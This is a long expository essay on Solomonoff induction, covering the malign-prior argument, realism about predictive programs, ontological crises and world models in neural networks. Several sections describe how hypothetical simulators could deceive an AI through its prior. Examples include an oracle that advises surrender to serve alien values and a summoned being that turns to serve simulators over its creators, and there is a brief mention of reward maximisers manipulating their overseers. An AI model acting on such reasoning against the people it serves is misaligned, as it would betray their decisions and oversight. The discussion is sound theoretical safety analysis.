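Solomonoff induction's guarantee seems to rule out serious deception, because the agent's total log loss can exceed that of a 1,300-bit program for the real world by at most 1,300 bits, however many simulators there are.

The guarantee limits the agent's total loss in bits, regardless of what the agent does with its predictions. Suppose that simulators hold 99.9 per cent of the weight when the agent faces an important decision, and that they all mislead it in the same way. The agent then gives what really happens a probability of about 0.001, a loss of ten bits. It could make 130 mistakes of this size and stay within its guarantee. Each simulator can deceive the agent only once, because it loses all its weight when it prints the wrong bits. But a single deception may be disastrous if the agent is deciding whether to start a war.

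Readers of Wyeth's post argued about this in the comments. One preferred a version of Solomonoff induction that limits program length and running time, and relied on its bound on total error. Another replied that if a hypothesis contains an agent with goals, that agent can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds exclude such hypotheses.

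Simulators can make some false predictions without losing the agent's trust. If they predict that a safe action would end in disaster, the agent avoids that action and never receives the percepts that would show the prediction was false. The agent with a dogmatic prior, in the second section, stays idle for the same reason.

In an extreme case that Xu attributes to Christiano, a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to construct the goals that will govern the entire future. Many simulators would want to influence that choice, and by the time anyone noticed an error, it would be too late to correct it.

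The convergence theorem may not apply if people act on the predictions of a true Solomonoff inductor, because their later percepts then depend on those predictions, which no program can compute.

### Could the simulators understand the agent well enough?

Because the universal prior is uncomputable, simulators in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). They can at most study people who use a computable approximation, and it isn't obvious that this tells them how to influence the universal prior itself.

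Simulators can influence the approximation only if their own universe is among the programs it runs. Their simulation then contains a copy of their universe, which contains a copy of the simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above because it also has to compute galaxies irrelevant to the plan. By the time the simulators see somebody read a bit from their universe, the event that determined the bit is in their distant past. They might guess that a channel someone has used once will be used again, but to choose what to write, they would have to forecast another world's far future without simulating it.

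Anyone who wants a practical approximation of the universal prior will probably favour fast programs. A program that computes a universe in which life evolves and simulates other universes is extremely slow. Nostalgebraist concludes that the simulators can reason about fast approximations but not influence them, and that they can't reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it.

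In the first reply to the post, a commenter compares the simulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess whom the government will trust and exploit the weaknesses of the other nine without building a second government to experiment on. People can often manipulate a process they understand but cannot run. The commenter also denies that useful theories are always quick to compute, since theories in physics can take an enormous amount of time.

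Nostalgebraist answers that a small approximation error sometimes makes a large difference to the result. The layer of slowed air around an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but a model of the airflow that omits it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. He suspects that the same problem arises when a universe tries to predict a prior that contains that universe.

His objection damages the later steps of Christiano's argument more than the earlier ones. Until someone consults the prior, her percepts can come from an ordinary computable world, and the simulators could reproduce them exactly. But they may be unable to work out which false prediction would get them what they want.

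### Would rival simulators cancel out?

Simulators in different universes presumably want different things. If equal numbers push a decision in each direction, none of them gains anything, so perhaps they won't try.

Xu doubts that rival simulators would balance each other out. The simplest universe of simulators may dominate even if it is only ten bits simpler than the next. Simulators with different aims will also care about different decisions. And if a hundred equally simple universes did compete over one decision, each could try to influence it with a probability of 1 per cent and get a hundredth of the gains on average. Christiano expects the simulators to strike bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources on fighting each other.

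Even if simulators with opposing aims balanced each other perfectly, they would still distort the agent's judgement. Suppose the real-world program gives a plan a 95 per cent chance of success. If simulators hold 99.9 per cent of the weight, and half of them write "success" while the other half write "failure", the agent gives the plan a chance of about 50 per cent. The agent has lost nearly all of what it knew about the plan, although nobody controls the agent. It is safe only if most of the simulators don't interfere with this particular prediction.

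### The argument without a simplicity prior

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without relying on program length. In its story, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation makes unjust territorial demands, and the government asks the oracle how likely the president is to approve of the outcome in ten years, first if humanity goes to war and then if it gives in.

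By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the oracle reasons that simulating only an oracle and its percepts takes little computation, so there may be millions of simulated decisions of this kind for every real one. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common than human values among possible simulators. Simulators with the aliens' values would show a disapproving president to any oracle that recommended war. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of their simulations and predicts that giving in will please the president.

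This version needs only a belief in many simulations and a guess about what the simulators want. Solomonoff induction becomes relevant when the universe is infinite, because counting simulations no longer makes sense and one has to weight them in some way. The simulators might then run one simulation in a place with a very short description instead of running millions. According to the post, disputes about whether life can evolve in tiny programs are a distraction, since simulators in universes like ours could run more simulations instead.

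It traces the bad advice mainly to the government asking for the probability of an observation instead of expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for every real one. In the real world, the president would approve of war with a probability of 0.9 and of giving in with a probability of 0.2. In the simulations, the president always approves of giving in and never of war. An oracle that doesn't know whether it is simulated gives war a 0.09 per cent chance of approval and giving in a 99.9 per cent chance. But a real decision might matter a million times as much as one in a short simulation, because the fate of whole planets depends on it. If we weight each case by its importance, war scores 900,000 and giving in scores 201,000.

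Giving the oracle the right probabilities would be harder. A farmer whose planet the government has handed over to the aliens could object that nobody would simulate his whole life just to influence an oracle. This is a good argument from his point of view. But the oracle can answer that if it is in a simulation that uses little compute, the farmer exists only while he is making his complaint.

Commenters questioned whether an oracle could learn anything about the simulators' aims. One argued that being in a simulation supports every possible aim equally, however much computing power the oracle has. The post's author replied that even slight information would be enough, and that all simulators share an interest in having us hand power to an AI whose job is to work out what simulators want and serve them.

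### Does it matter in practice?

A commenter on *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that the effect becomes much weaker if people can make unlimited copies of a Solomonoff inductor, linking to Charlie Steiner's post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* The more users of the prior a universe contains, the fewer extra bits it takes to find one of them, so the simulators save less by concentrating on users. Singling out a particular user still takes bits, but the simulators have to do that too.

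Several people who take the argument seriously also expect it to have little practical effect. Xu says it may be irrelevant because the universal prior is so hard to compute, and Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Users might also be able to protect themselves by basing their choice of universal machine on some very precise detail of history, such as the exact times of a million raindrops. Simulators who lacked the resources to reproduce that history wouldn't know which version of the prior to target, and they would lose much of their anthropic update.

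Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review below Xu's post. She thinks the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are Cartesian, like AIXI's, although Solomonoff induction makes it look like a quirk of one strange prior. Such an agent could reason about what civilisations in simple universes tend to do, as the oracle does, without running the simulators' universe. She therefore expects neither a speed prior nor a neural network to be safe in principle, although a weak system would be safe as long as it couldn't follow the reasoning.

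A strict limit on running time would exclude most programs that compute a universe. One of Wyeth's commenters notes that it would also exclude the program for our own universe, because our physics is so slow to compute. The agent's best remaining program might then be another, faster method of induction whose prior nobody has examined.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

Wyeth at first thought there was no attack to worry about. If the universal prior is the right way to weigh evidence, and it gives a high probability to simulators who will interfere, then we too should expect them to interfere, and an agent that prepares for this is well informed.

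Wyeth now thinks the agent lacks our knowledge that anyone who reasons about our universe is part of it. Without that knowledge, the agent treats the fact that its percepts come from a robot's camera as a surprise that needs explaining, and the simulators provide an explanation. He compares this to a religious argument from design, in which it seems unlikely that you would be a conscious being rather than a rock, so perhaps a conscious being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, and you should therefore do what He wants.

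Kosoy makes a similar point with a story. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being comes to understand the world's laws, but she can't explain why she is the summoned one and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Then she works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate someone in exactly her position in order to win her over. This explains why she is who she is, though not the laws she has discovered, and she starts to serve the simulators instead of the wizards. Kosoy blames the being's Cartesian way of forming hypotheses. Simulators can't shorten the pointer in an agent's hypotheses if those hypotheses don't need one, as in the infra-Bayesian physicalism of the previous section.

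One reader objected that no argument about other universes would get him to stab his family. He suggested building an AI that stops and asks for help whenever a plan seems good in one way and terrible in another. Kosoy answered that such an AI would stop constantly if it reacted to every small conflict, and that if it ignored conflicts below some threshold, the simulators' hypothesis would get past this check because it would seem astronomically more likely to the AI than the truth.

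The table for Predictoria helps show where the mistake might lie. Telling the agent that a reasoner receives its percepts wouldn't change the odds, because that is true under both programs. The prior would have to change to give each universe's weight only to the reasoners in it. If this shortened the real program's pointer from 300 bits to 100 and left the simulators' pointer at 200, the real program would be 130 bits shorter than theirs, and the agent would no longer believe in Adversaria. In that case, the belief came from the prior spreading its weight over stars, dust and people, and we would have no reason to share it. To make this change, someone would first have to define a reasoner precisely enough to write the definition into the prior.

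The same repair wouldn't help if simulators run far more copies of decision-makers than exist outside simulations. A prior based on counting reasoners would then also favour the simulation, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's argument. The agent's belief would follow correctly from its assumptions, but there would still be a danger that it acts on the belief without considering how much is at stake in each case.

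Another of Wyeth's commenters thinks the problem is how the agent makes decisions. Simulators gain something only if the agent would respond to them, so they have no reason to simulate an agent that would ignore them, and such an agent can safely give them little weight. The reply was that the agent wouldn't recognise the simulators as enemies. It would just expect certain actions to turn out terribly, and every way of making decisions has to start from what the agent expects.

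Xu considers a similar way for whole civilisations to avoid the problem. If everyone realises that the universal prior is malign and refuses to use it, nobody has a reason to manipulate it. This fails if even one civilisation has so much computing power that it starts making decisions with a close approximation of the prior before anyone there has thought of the danger.

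## Do programs that predict percepts say anything about unobserved things?

The argument about malign simulators assumes that a program can describe a world with planets and inhabitants. Solomonoff induction only requires a program to print the right bits, and people disagree about whether we can learn anything more from the program.

The disagreement resembles an old one about science. Scientific realists hold that a good theory describes what exists, including things nobody can observe, while instrumentalists hold that a theory need only predict observations. An instrumentalist about Solomonoff induction treats its programs as tools for predicting the next percept. A realist treats the short programs as descriptions, perhaps rough ones, of the world that produces the percepts.

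Realists and their opponents accept the same predictions, so no percept can settle the dispute between them. Realists have the harder case to make, because several theories can fit every observation and still differ on what exists. They need a criterion for choosing among these theories, and program length is the obvious candidate.

### Is the method solipsistic?

Solipsism is the view that nothing exists apart from one's own mind. *Solomonoff's solipsism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that Solomonoff induction assigns zero probability to solipsism being false. Its reason is that all the weight goes to one-dimensional sequences of states, in which each state has exactly one successor. The author later limited the claim to deterministic computers.

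One commenter replied that this confuses a model with its predictions. A program can contain the laws of a universe, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with particular senses, yet it may predict only that the next bit has a 90 per cent chance of being 0. Another commenter imagined a program that computes an eternal universe but predicts that the percepts will soon stop because the camera is about to fail.

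A program can represent many objects at once even if each of its states has only one successor. The record of a chess game is a single sequence of positions, but each position can contain up to 32 pieces. A deterministic universe full of galaxies also passes through one state after another.

A critic in the same discussion accepted that a larger reality might contain the predicted sequence, but objected that this idea is not part of Solomonoff's method. The reply was that a hypothesis can be any computable model, including one that also describes a larger reality when queried. This refutes the charge of solipsism, since many of the surviving programs compute far more than one mind's experience. But the prediction rule uses only the output tape, so someone still has to explain how to query the rest of the program.

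### From code to things

The LessWrong commenter TAG has argued in several discussions that a program does not by itself describe anything, because its instructions refer to operations inside the computer and not to the outside world. TAG accepts that Solomonoff induction can predict.

Physics students learn that the f in f = ma stands for force. They couldn't work this out from the equation alone, since the equation for electrical power, P = IV, has the same form. Suppose a program multiplies 2 by 3 and uses the result to calculate the brightness of a pixel. The computer does the same thing whether the 2 and the 3 stand for a mass and an acceleration or a current and a voltage. Renaming a variable from MASS to X17 would not change what the program does.

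TAG concludes that Solomonoff induction is in a worse position than ordinary physics. Physicists already have the difficult task of working out what things their equations describe, and someone who has only machine code must first recover the equations. Searching through readable source code instead wouldn't help much, because an object-oriented language would favour worlds made of objects, and a procedural one would favour worlds made of processes.

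A realist can reply that a whole program is less ambiguous than a single multiplication. If the same number also determines how far a spring stretches, how slowly a cart picks up speed and how hard it hits a wall, the number plays the role of mass, and few other interpretations would fit. On Chalmers's structuralism, playing that role is all there is to being mass. TAG answers that a human supplied this interpretation, not the formal method. This is true of the method as Solomonoff defined it, but how much it matters depends on how arbitrary the interpretation is.

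### A galaxy beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) argues for realism using the example of a photon that someone sends into the empty space between galaxy clusters. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect the sender. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to suppose that the photon disappears at that time.

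The same reasoning applies to a galaxy. In *Cosmological Horizons*, Swinburne (1966) argues that we can use the laws of physics to infer how a galaxy we see now will develop after we lose sight of it. For regions beyond the horizon more generally, he relies on the cosmological principle, that conditions there are largely the same as here.

Suppose a program computes an agent's world and prints the agent's percepts. It continues to compute a galaxy after the last of the galaxy's light has reached the agent's camera, because the program's laws apply everywhere. A program in which the galaxy vanishes needs an additional rule, such as "erase whatever can no longer affect the camera". If this rule takes 40 bits, the program that keeps the galaxy has 2^40 (about a trillion) times the weight of the other. Keeping the galaxy takes more memory, but Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise a program for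 using memory.

Yudkowsky distinguishes between believing in the implied invisible and the additional invisible. We believe the laws because they explain what we see, and they imply that the photon continues, so we need no separate belief about it. Believing that a dust speck stopped the photon on its way would add an unseen event for no reason. In a later essay, *The Fabric of Real Things*, he imagines the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly forming a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. Nobody could ever check whether this happened, but he considers the claim meaningful and false.

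However, the program that keeps the galaxy and the program that deletes it print the same percepts forever. Swapping their weights, so that the deleting program led by a trillion to one, would leave every prediction the same. A realist who treats the first program's greater weight as evidence that the galaxy still exists has to assume that the program describes a world containing the galaxy, and that shorter programs are more likely to be true even when percepts can't distinguish them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made the first assumption explicit, arguing that Solomonoff induction doesn't refer to photons, so we must first use it to find the laws and then use the laws to reason about photons.

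One commenter saw no point in arguing about whether the universe ends at the limit of what can affect us, since people who believe it does expect the same experiences as everyone else. Another objected to Yudkowsky's remark that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy, because the evidence for that law comes from cases people have examined and can't show what happens in a case nobody could ever examine. The realist has to rely instead on the claim that a law without exceptions is simpler.

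An instrumentalist can also believe only that the laws hold wherever they can affect us. Both programs imply this, so it is at least as probable as either program. The realist can hardly call this belief false, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know about the galaxy.

The preference for keeping the galaxy also depends on ignoring running time. A program that erases distant galaxies no longer has to compute them. If this made it 2^50 times faster, a speed prior that divides each weight by running time would turn a 2^40-fold preference for keeping the galaxy into a 2^10-fold preference for deleting it, and no percept would show which prior was right.

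### The same probabilities from different worlds

The universal prior assigns probabilities to strings of percepts. Different beliefs about the world can lead to the same probabilities, even in a simple case.

Suppose a stream will be either all zeros or all ones. One agent gives equal weight to two deterministic programs, one for each stream. A second agent gives all its weight to one program, which flips a coin before the first bit and repeats the result forever. Both agents give each stream a probability of 1/2, and after seeing a 0, both are certain that only zeros will follow. But only the second agent believes that a random event took place before the first percept. Someone who knew only these probabilities couldn't tell which agent had assigned them.

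The realist can answer by looking at the weights of the individual programs instead of the total they give each string. But the theorems about prediction don't single out one set of weights, as Sterkenburg's example of the biased coin showed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a similar choice. One can take a predictor literally, as a hypothesis about how the sequence arises, or treat the weighted average as an effective way of combining predictions without assuming that any predictor is true.

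### Forces or paths?

Programs of almost the same length can also differ in what they imply exists. For example, classical mechanics has more than one formulation, and each gives the same predictions.

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later, and gravity reduces its upward speed by 10 metres per second every second. In Newton's formulation, a force acts on the ball at each moment. The ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, stops rising after one second at a height of 5 metres, and falls back.

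The principle of least action applies to whole paths instead, and doesn't use forces. A path's action is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the two seconds. The ball follows the path with the smallest action. (In general the action only has to be stationary, meaning that small changes to the path hardly affect it.) For smooth arcs that peak at 4, 5 and 6 metres, the action is -32, -33.3 and -32 joule-seconds, so the ball rises to 5 metres.

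Suppose a program that uses forces takes 1,000 bits and one that uses paths takes 1,003. If we read the weights literally, they favour a world with forces by 8 to 1. On a universal machine with a built-in routine for finding minimums, they might favour a world without forces. Neither result seems to be evidence about whether forces exist.

*The Strong Occam's Razor* (2010) raises this problem for the formulation based on action, which physicists call Lagrangian, and a third one, the Hamiltonian. It asks whether this is the same problem as deciding whether "physics as we know it" is more probable than "Odin created physics as we know it". The Odin case is easier because a claim can't become more probable when we add another claim to it. That rule doesn't help with forces and paths, since neither formulation is the other plus something extra. It also doesn't help with the galaxy, because one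 program implies that the galaxy still exists and the other implies that it doesn't.

*If two explanations yield the exact same predictions* concludes that two such explanations are one belief in two representations. If someone modifies an Earth-centred theory until it makes every prediction of modern astronomy, it no longer makes the old theory's claims. The definition of probability in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* fits this view. It defines the probability of a function as the probability that a random program computes it, so the weights of programs that compute the same function are added together. The two mechanics programs would then together have 1.125 times the weight of the shorter one, and nobody would have to choose between them.

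But if two programs that make all the same predictions express the same belief, then so do the program that keeps the galaxy and the program that deletes it. That leaves no question about whether the galaxy still exists, as the instrumentalist wanted. A realist needs a stricter test, by which the force and path formulations are the same theory but the two galaxy programs are not.

Such a test could compare the programs' structure. We can calculate the force on the ball at every moment from its path, and reconstruct the path from the forces. But after the deletion, nothing in the second galaxy program's state corresponds to the stars that the first is still computing. Comparing structure seems the right way to separate these cases, but nobody has a general method for deciding when two programs have the same structure. Such a method would have to treat programs that differ only in the order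 of their steps as the same, while still separating the galaxy programs.

### Putting questions to the programs

The best realist proposal is to ask all the surviving programs about an unobserved place and combine their answers. Let w(p) be the weight of program p, and let A(p, Q) be 1 if the world that p computes gives the answer "yes" to question Q, and 0 if the answer is "no". Then

P(Q) = Σ w(p) · A(p, Q) / Σ w(p)

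The agent in the first section could ask about a Canadian invasion only by asking whether a later frame would show a news page about it. With this formula, it could ask about the invasion itself, even if no camera ever recorded the news.

The formula can also handle chance. Suppose the laws give a star in the vanished galaxy a one in four chance of exploding. A program can read two extra bits from its tape and let the star explode only if both are 1. The two bits have four possible values, which gives four programs, each two bits longer than the original. All four print the same percepts as the original, and the star explodes in one of them. If these are the only programs considered, the formula gives the explosion a probability of 1/4, which matches the laws.

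Some programs don't determine an answer to a question about unobserved things. For example, a program that only copies out the percepts doesn't compute a galaxy or Canada. If programs with 90 per cent of the weight imply "yes", 5 per cent imply "no" and 5 per cent imply neither, the probability of "yes" could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on how we treat the last group. Other questions might have no answer in any program, such as whether the sanitiser on someone's hand is part of the hand. One defender of Solomonoff induction suggests that such a question isn't really about the world.

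The answer depends on A, which contains a decoder, a rule for reading the program's internal state as a world. An unrestricted decoder could find any world in any program. For example, it could read a counter that ticks from one to a million as the history of a galaxy if it contained a table matching each tick to an arrangement of stars. The realist can exclude this by counting the decoder's bits, as Solomonoff induction does for the pointer and bridge rule. The table might take billions of bits, while a decoder for a program that actually computes the galaxy might take 200.

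The realist can also require the decoder to report correctly on everything the agent has observed. Some decoders meet this requirement but are wrong about unobserved things, such as one that reports every galaxy beyond the horizon as empty space. If that exception adds 20 bits, a simplicity prior favours the decoder without it by about a million to one. As with green and grue, this preference depends on simplicity and on the language we measure it in. No percept can confirm the choice of decoder, but none could confirm the choice between the galaxy programs either.

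It is also unclear whether to look for unobserved things in the program's laws or in the machine's calculations. Some programming languages use lazy evaluation, calculating a value only when something else needs it. On a universal machine that worked this way, the 1,300-bit program would never compute the galaxy after it passed the horizon, because no later percept depends on it. The program's text would be unchanged, and its laws would still cover the galaxy. If the galaxy's existence shouldn't depend on how the computer evaluates the program, the realist should ask what the laws imply, not what the machine calculates. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that we believe in the photon because the laws imply it.

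### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith thinks it takes more faith to treat the winning program as a description of the world than to use it for prediction. Suppose we live in an ordinary, unsimulated universe, but our chosen machine happens to have a short program that runs the Game of Life until it simulates our physics. From that program, we would wrongly conclude that a grid of cells underlies our world, and we could not discover the mistake through further observation.

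To trust the program, we would need to believe that the machine's preference for some strings over others is a guide to what exists. Carlsmith says a definite answer isn't enough, because favouring hypotheses that remind you of your mother's apple pie also gives one. Some people hope simplicity is objective, so that intelligent beings in any world would agree about it. Carlsmith suspects this mistakes a feature of human brains for a feature of reality. He admits, though, that nobody else has a satisfying way to choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations.

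He also doubts the prior's picture of the observer. It treats a person as a fixed eye that watches ones and zeros pass on a tape, but people see milk and fire engines rather than raw bits. The sequence of percepts is supposed to be the one thing the method can take for granted, yet someone has to decide what goes into it.

A realist can answer part of this by claiming only that the galaxy exists. The Game of Life program and the direct program differ in what underlies physics, but both contain the galaxy, and deleting it from either would take an extra rule. If that rule adds 40 bits to each program, the odds that the galaxy exists are about a trillion to one, whichever program has more weight. The agent could then have strong support for the galaxy's existence without knowing what it is ultimately made of.

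An agent can infer unobserved things this way only if the high-weight programs agree about them. In a simulated world, the simulators might save memory by deleting whatever their subjects can no longer see. The program for the host world wouldn't need an extra rule for this, because the simulators' decision would follow from the host world's laws. An agent that thought it was simulated would therefore have to consider how likely its simulators were to delete things it could no longer see.

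Carlsmith also reports that some people avoid the problem of truth by treating the choice of machine as an ethical one. On their view, giving a hypothesis a short program means caring more about it, not thinking it more likely. The trillion-to-one ratio would then measure how much more the agent cares about worlds in which the galaxy survives. Carlsmith is sceptical of this view, at least when people add it as a casual afterthought without working out how it would affect the rest of what we call knowledge.

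### Caring about what one will never see

Yudkowsky gives a practical reason to ask about things we can't observe. Suppose we could send a spaceship to found a colony so far away that the colonists could never send a message back. Someone who says that the colony's existence is an empty question would still have to decide whether launching the ship is worth the effort for the sake of the people who would live there.

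One commenter on the essay makes the same point with a sealed black box that tortures a person for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. The commenter cares about what happens inside, although nobody will ever observe it. An instrumentalist can correctly object that caring about something is no evidence that it exists, so these examples don't prove realism. But they show that an agent that cares about things it will never observe needs more than a prediction of its own percepts.

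AIXI can't have a goal of this kind. Suppose that launching the ship reduces AIXI's reward by one unit, and that AIXI will never receive a percept from the colony. Then it won't launch the ship, however much weight it gives to programs in which the colonists flourish.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, raises a different objection to using reward as a goal. An agent that maximises reward will try to predict whoever provides the rewards, and may manipulate them. He considers agents that instead use a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations. He also considers value learners, which are uncertain about the right utility function and treat their observations as evidence about it. *universal agents and utility functions* similarly proposes replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function on histories. A commenter on it replied that the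 problem isn't so easy if the goal concerns states of the external world.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that such an agent has a best policy if its utility function on histories is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can collect a single reward of 1 - 1/t by acting at time t, it always does better to wait one more step.

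These utility functions still depend only on actions and percepts. If the agent's history is the same whether the colony flourishes or dies out, the agent's utility is the same too. A designer could reward the act of launching, but the agent would then launch even a ship that was certain to explode beyond the horizon.

Even a goal about histories requires some interpretation of the prior. Some programs stop printing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one. The missing probability could be interpreted as a chance of death, as Wyeth proposed for the anvil problem, or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for interpreting it as a chance of death.

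In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each risky action has a probability of 1/2 of ending the agent's percepts before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. If the agent dies when its percepts stop, always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has an expected value of 2/3.

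If the missing probability represents ignorance, a cautious agent can assume the worst continuation. When the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. The agent should now take the risk, even though it assigns the same probabilities to strings of percepts as before.

### When the agent's model changes

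A utility function on histories could depend on the colony indirectly. The history determines the weights of the programs, and a decoder could use those weights to calculate the expected number of colonists. A designer could use this number as the history's utility, as long as the resulting utility function was continuous. But the decoder would have to be able to count the colonists in any program that the agent might come to believe.

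Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) explains what happens when the decoder fails. Suppose an agent believes in classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and have no sharp boundaries. If its new model doesn't mention atoms, its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

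AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to rewards, and its percepts stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

He suggests translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and the agent's actions move the model from one state to another. One map gives the probabilities that each new state corresponds to various old states, and a second map does the reverse. A computer searches for the pair of maps that lets each model best simulate the other's state changes and percepts. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

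De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten searches, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

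That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in the third of the four places, which looks the same as the second. De Blanc's map matches the fourth place in the new corridor to the old third place, and divides the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The agent would then give the fourth place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5. These values come from the structure of the corridor, since the agent can't tell the places apart by its percepts. They are reasonable, but it isn't clear what could make them correct.

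The method also assumes that everything in the old model has a counterpart in the new one. Imagine an agent whose goal is to keep a household ghost happy. In its old model, the ghost is always either happy or unhappy, but the new model contains no ghost. Because the map must match every new state to some mixture of old ones, an agent using the translated goal would go on rating the house as if the ghost were partly happy. A person would probably give up the goal, though someone who had mainly wanted company might look for a human companion instead.

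De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He points out that people face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

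## Do systems trained only to predict recover the hidden state behind their data?

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction and inspect the programs it weights most heavily, but engineers can train neural networks to predict sequences and test what they have learned. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step so that the network gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in its data. Large language models are trained this way on text split into small units called tokens. In a simulated setting, experimenters know the hidden state that produced the data, such as the position of every piece on a board, and can check whether the network has recovered it.

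### Are language models approximations to Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues for the claim in its title, starting from the link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so the better the model predicts a text, the shorter the compressed text.

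Wan and Mei build a program that prints a text x by combining the model with the compressed text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed. The program recovers x and then uses the model to generate a continuation, which depends on the seed. Adding up 2^-length over the programs for all possible seeds gives a computable quantity, M̄(x).

M̄(x) is provably never larger than the universal prior M(x), because the programs it counts are only some of those in Solomonoff's sum. Training shortens the compressed text, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x). But the proof sets no limit on the remaining gap, which can be very large. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of pi, but a model that can't predict those digits needs about 3.3 million bits to store them.

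Wan and Mei's second theorem concerns predicting the next token. Dividing M̄ for the longer text by M̄ for the shorter one gives approximately the model's own probabilities, multiplied by a factor that disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. To reach Solomonoff's predictions, Wan and Mei also need the ratios of M̄ to be close to the ratios of M, which they assume for a "sufficiently trained" model. The inequality between M̄ and M doesn't imply this, because two values of M̄ can both lie below the corresponding values of M and still have the wrong ratio.

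The construction also builds the model's parameters into the universal machine, so they don't count towards the length of any program. The invariance theorem allows this, but the constant in the theorem could then be as large as the parameters themselves, which is 48 billion bits for a model with three billion 16-bit parameters. The same construction would work for a very poor predictor, so Sterkenburg's complaint that any computable method approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine applies again here.

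Wan and Mei use their theory to suggest which ten worked examples to show a language model before asking it to classify texts. They compared the examples on which the model had least confidence in the right answer with those on which it had most. The low-confidence examples gave better results in all twelve combinations of four models and three data sets, by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. The largest gain was in spotting spam, where accuracy rose from 76.6 to 90.1 per cent. The result is useful, but one could expect hard examples to help more even without a theory of universal induction, and the test doesn't examine what the model represents.

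Other researchers have tried to bring trained systems closer to Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly chosen programs. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* has a language model write six hypotheses about a small puzzle, then weights them by brevity and accuracy. The paper acknowledges that this method isn't universal, because the right hypothesis may not be among the six.

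### Finding a map inside a network

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and recovered the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Researchers usually recover hidden states with a probe, a small separate model trained to read the state from the numbers the network computes.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, applied this method to geography. The hidden world was the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The networks received only arbitrary codes for the cities and the answers to geometric questions about them. A typical line of training data gave the distance between city 0865 and city 4879 as 769. Other questions concerned angles, compass directions, areas, and whether the line between two cities crossed the line between two others.

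A probe could recover the coordinates from networks trained on most of the single tasks, but the internal arrangement differed greatly between tasks. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, while training on angles produced something closer to a flat sheet. When each network learned two or three tasks, the arrangements were more alike, even between networks with no task in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers Park measured. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a map of the world was visible in the two or three directions along which internal activity varied most, and seeing it required no probe trained on the coordinates.

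This is some of the best evidence that prediction can recover a hidden state. It also suggests a possible reason, which is that many internal arrangements are good enough for one kind of question, but fewer work for several kinds at once.

Park then tested whether the networks could extend this map to new cities. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network on 100,000 further examples of a single task involving them, mixed with older data. If the network used one map for every task, learning where the new cities were should have let it answer all seven kinds of question about them. After training on angles, it improved considerably on the other tasks. After training on distances, it could use the new cities only in questions about distance. When Park trained it on several tasks together, some of them hindered it from adding the new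 cities to its map.

There are at least two explanations. The network may have had several partial maps, or a single map that further training failed to update correctly. A probe can't easily distinguish between these, since it shows that information is present but not how the network uses it. The probe is also a decoder of the kind discussed in the previous section, so some of the structure in its output may come from the probe itself.

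### Orbits without gravity

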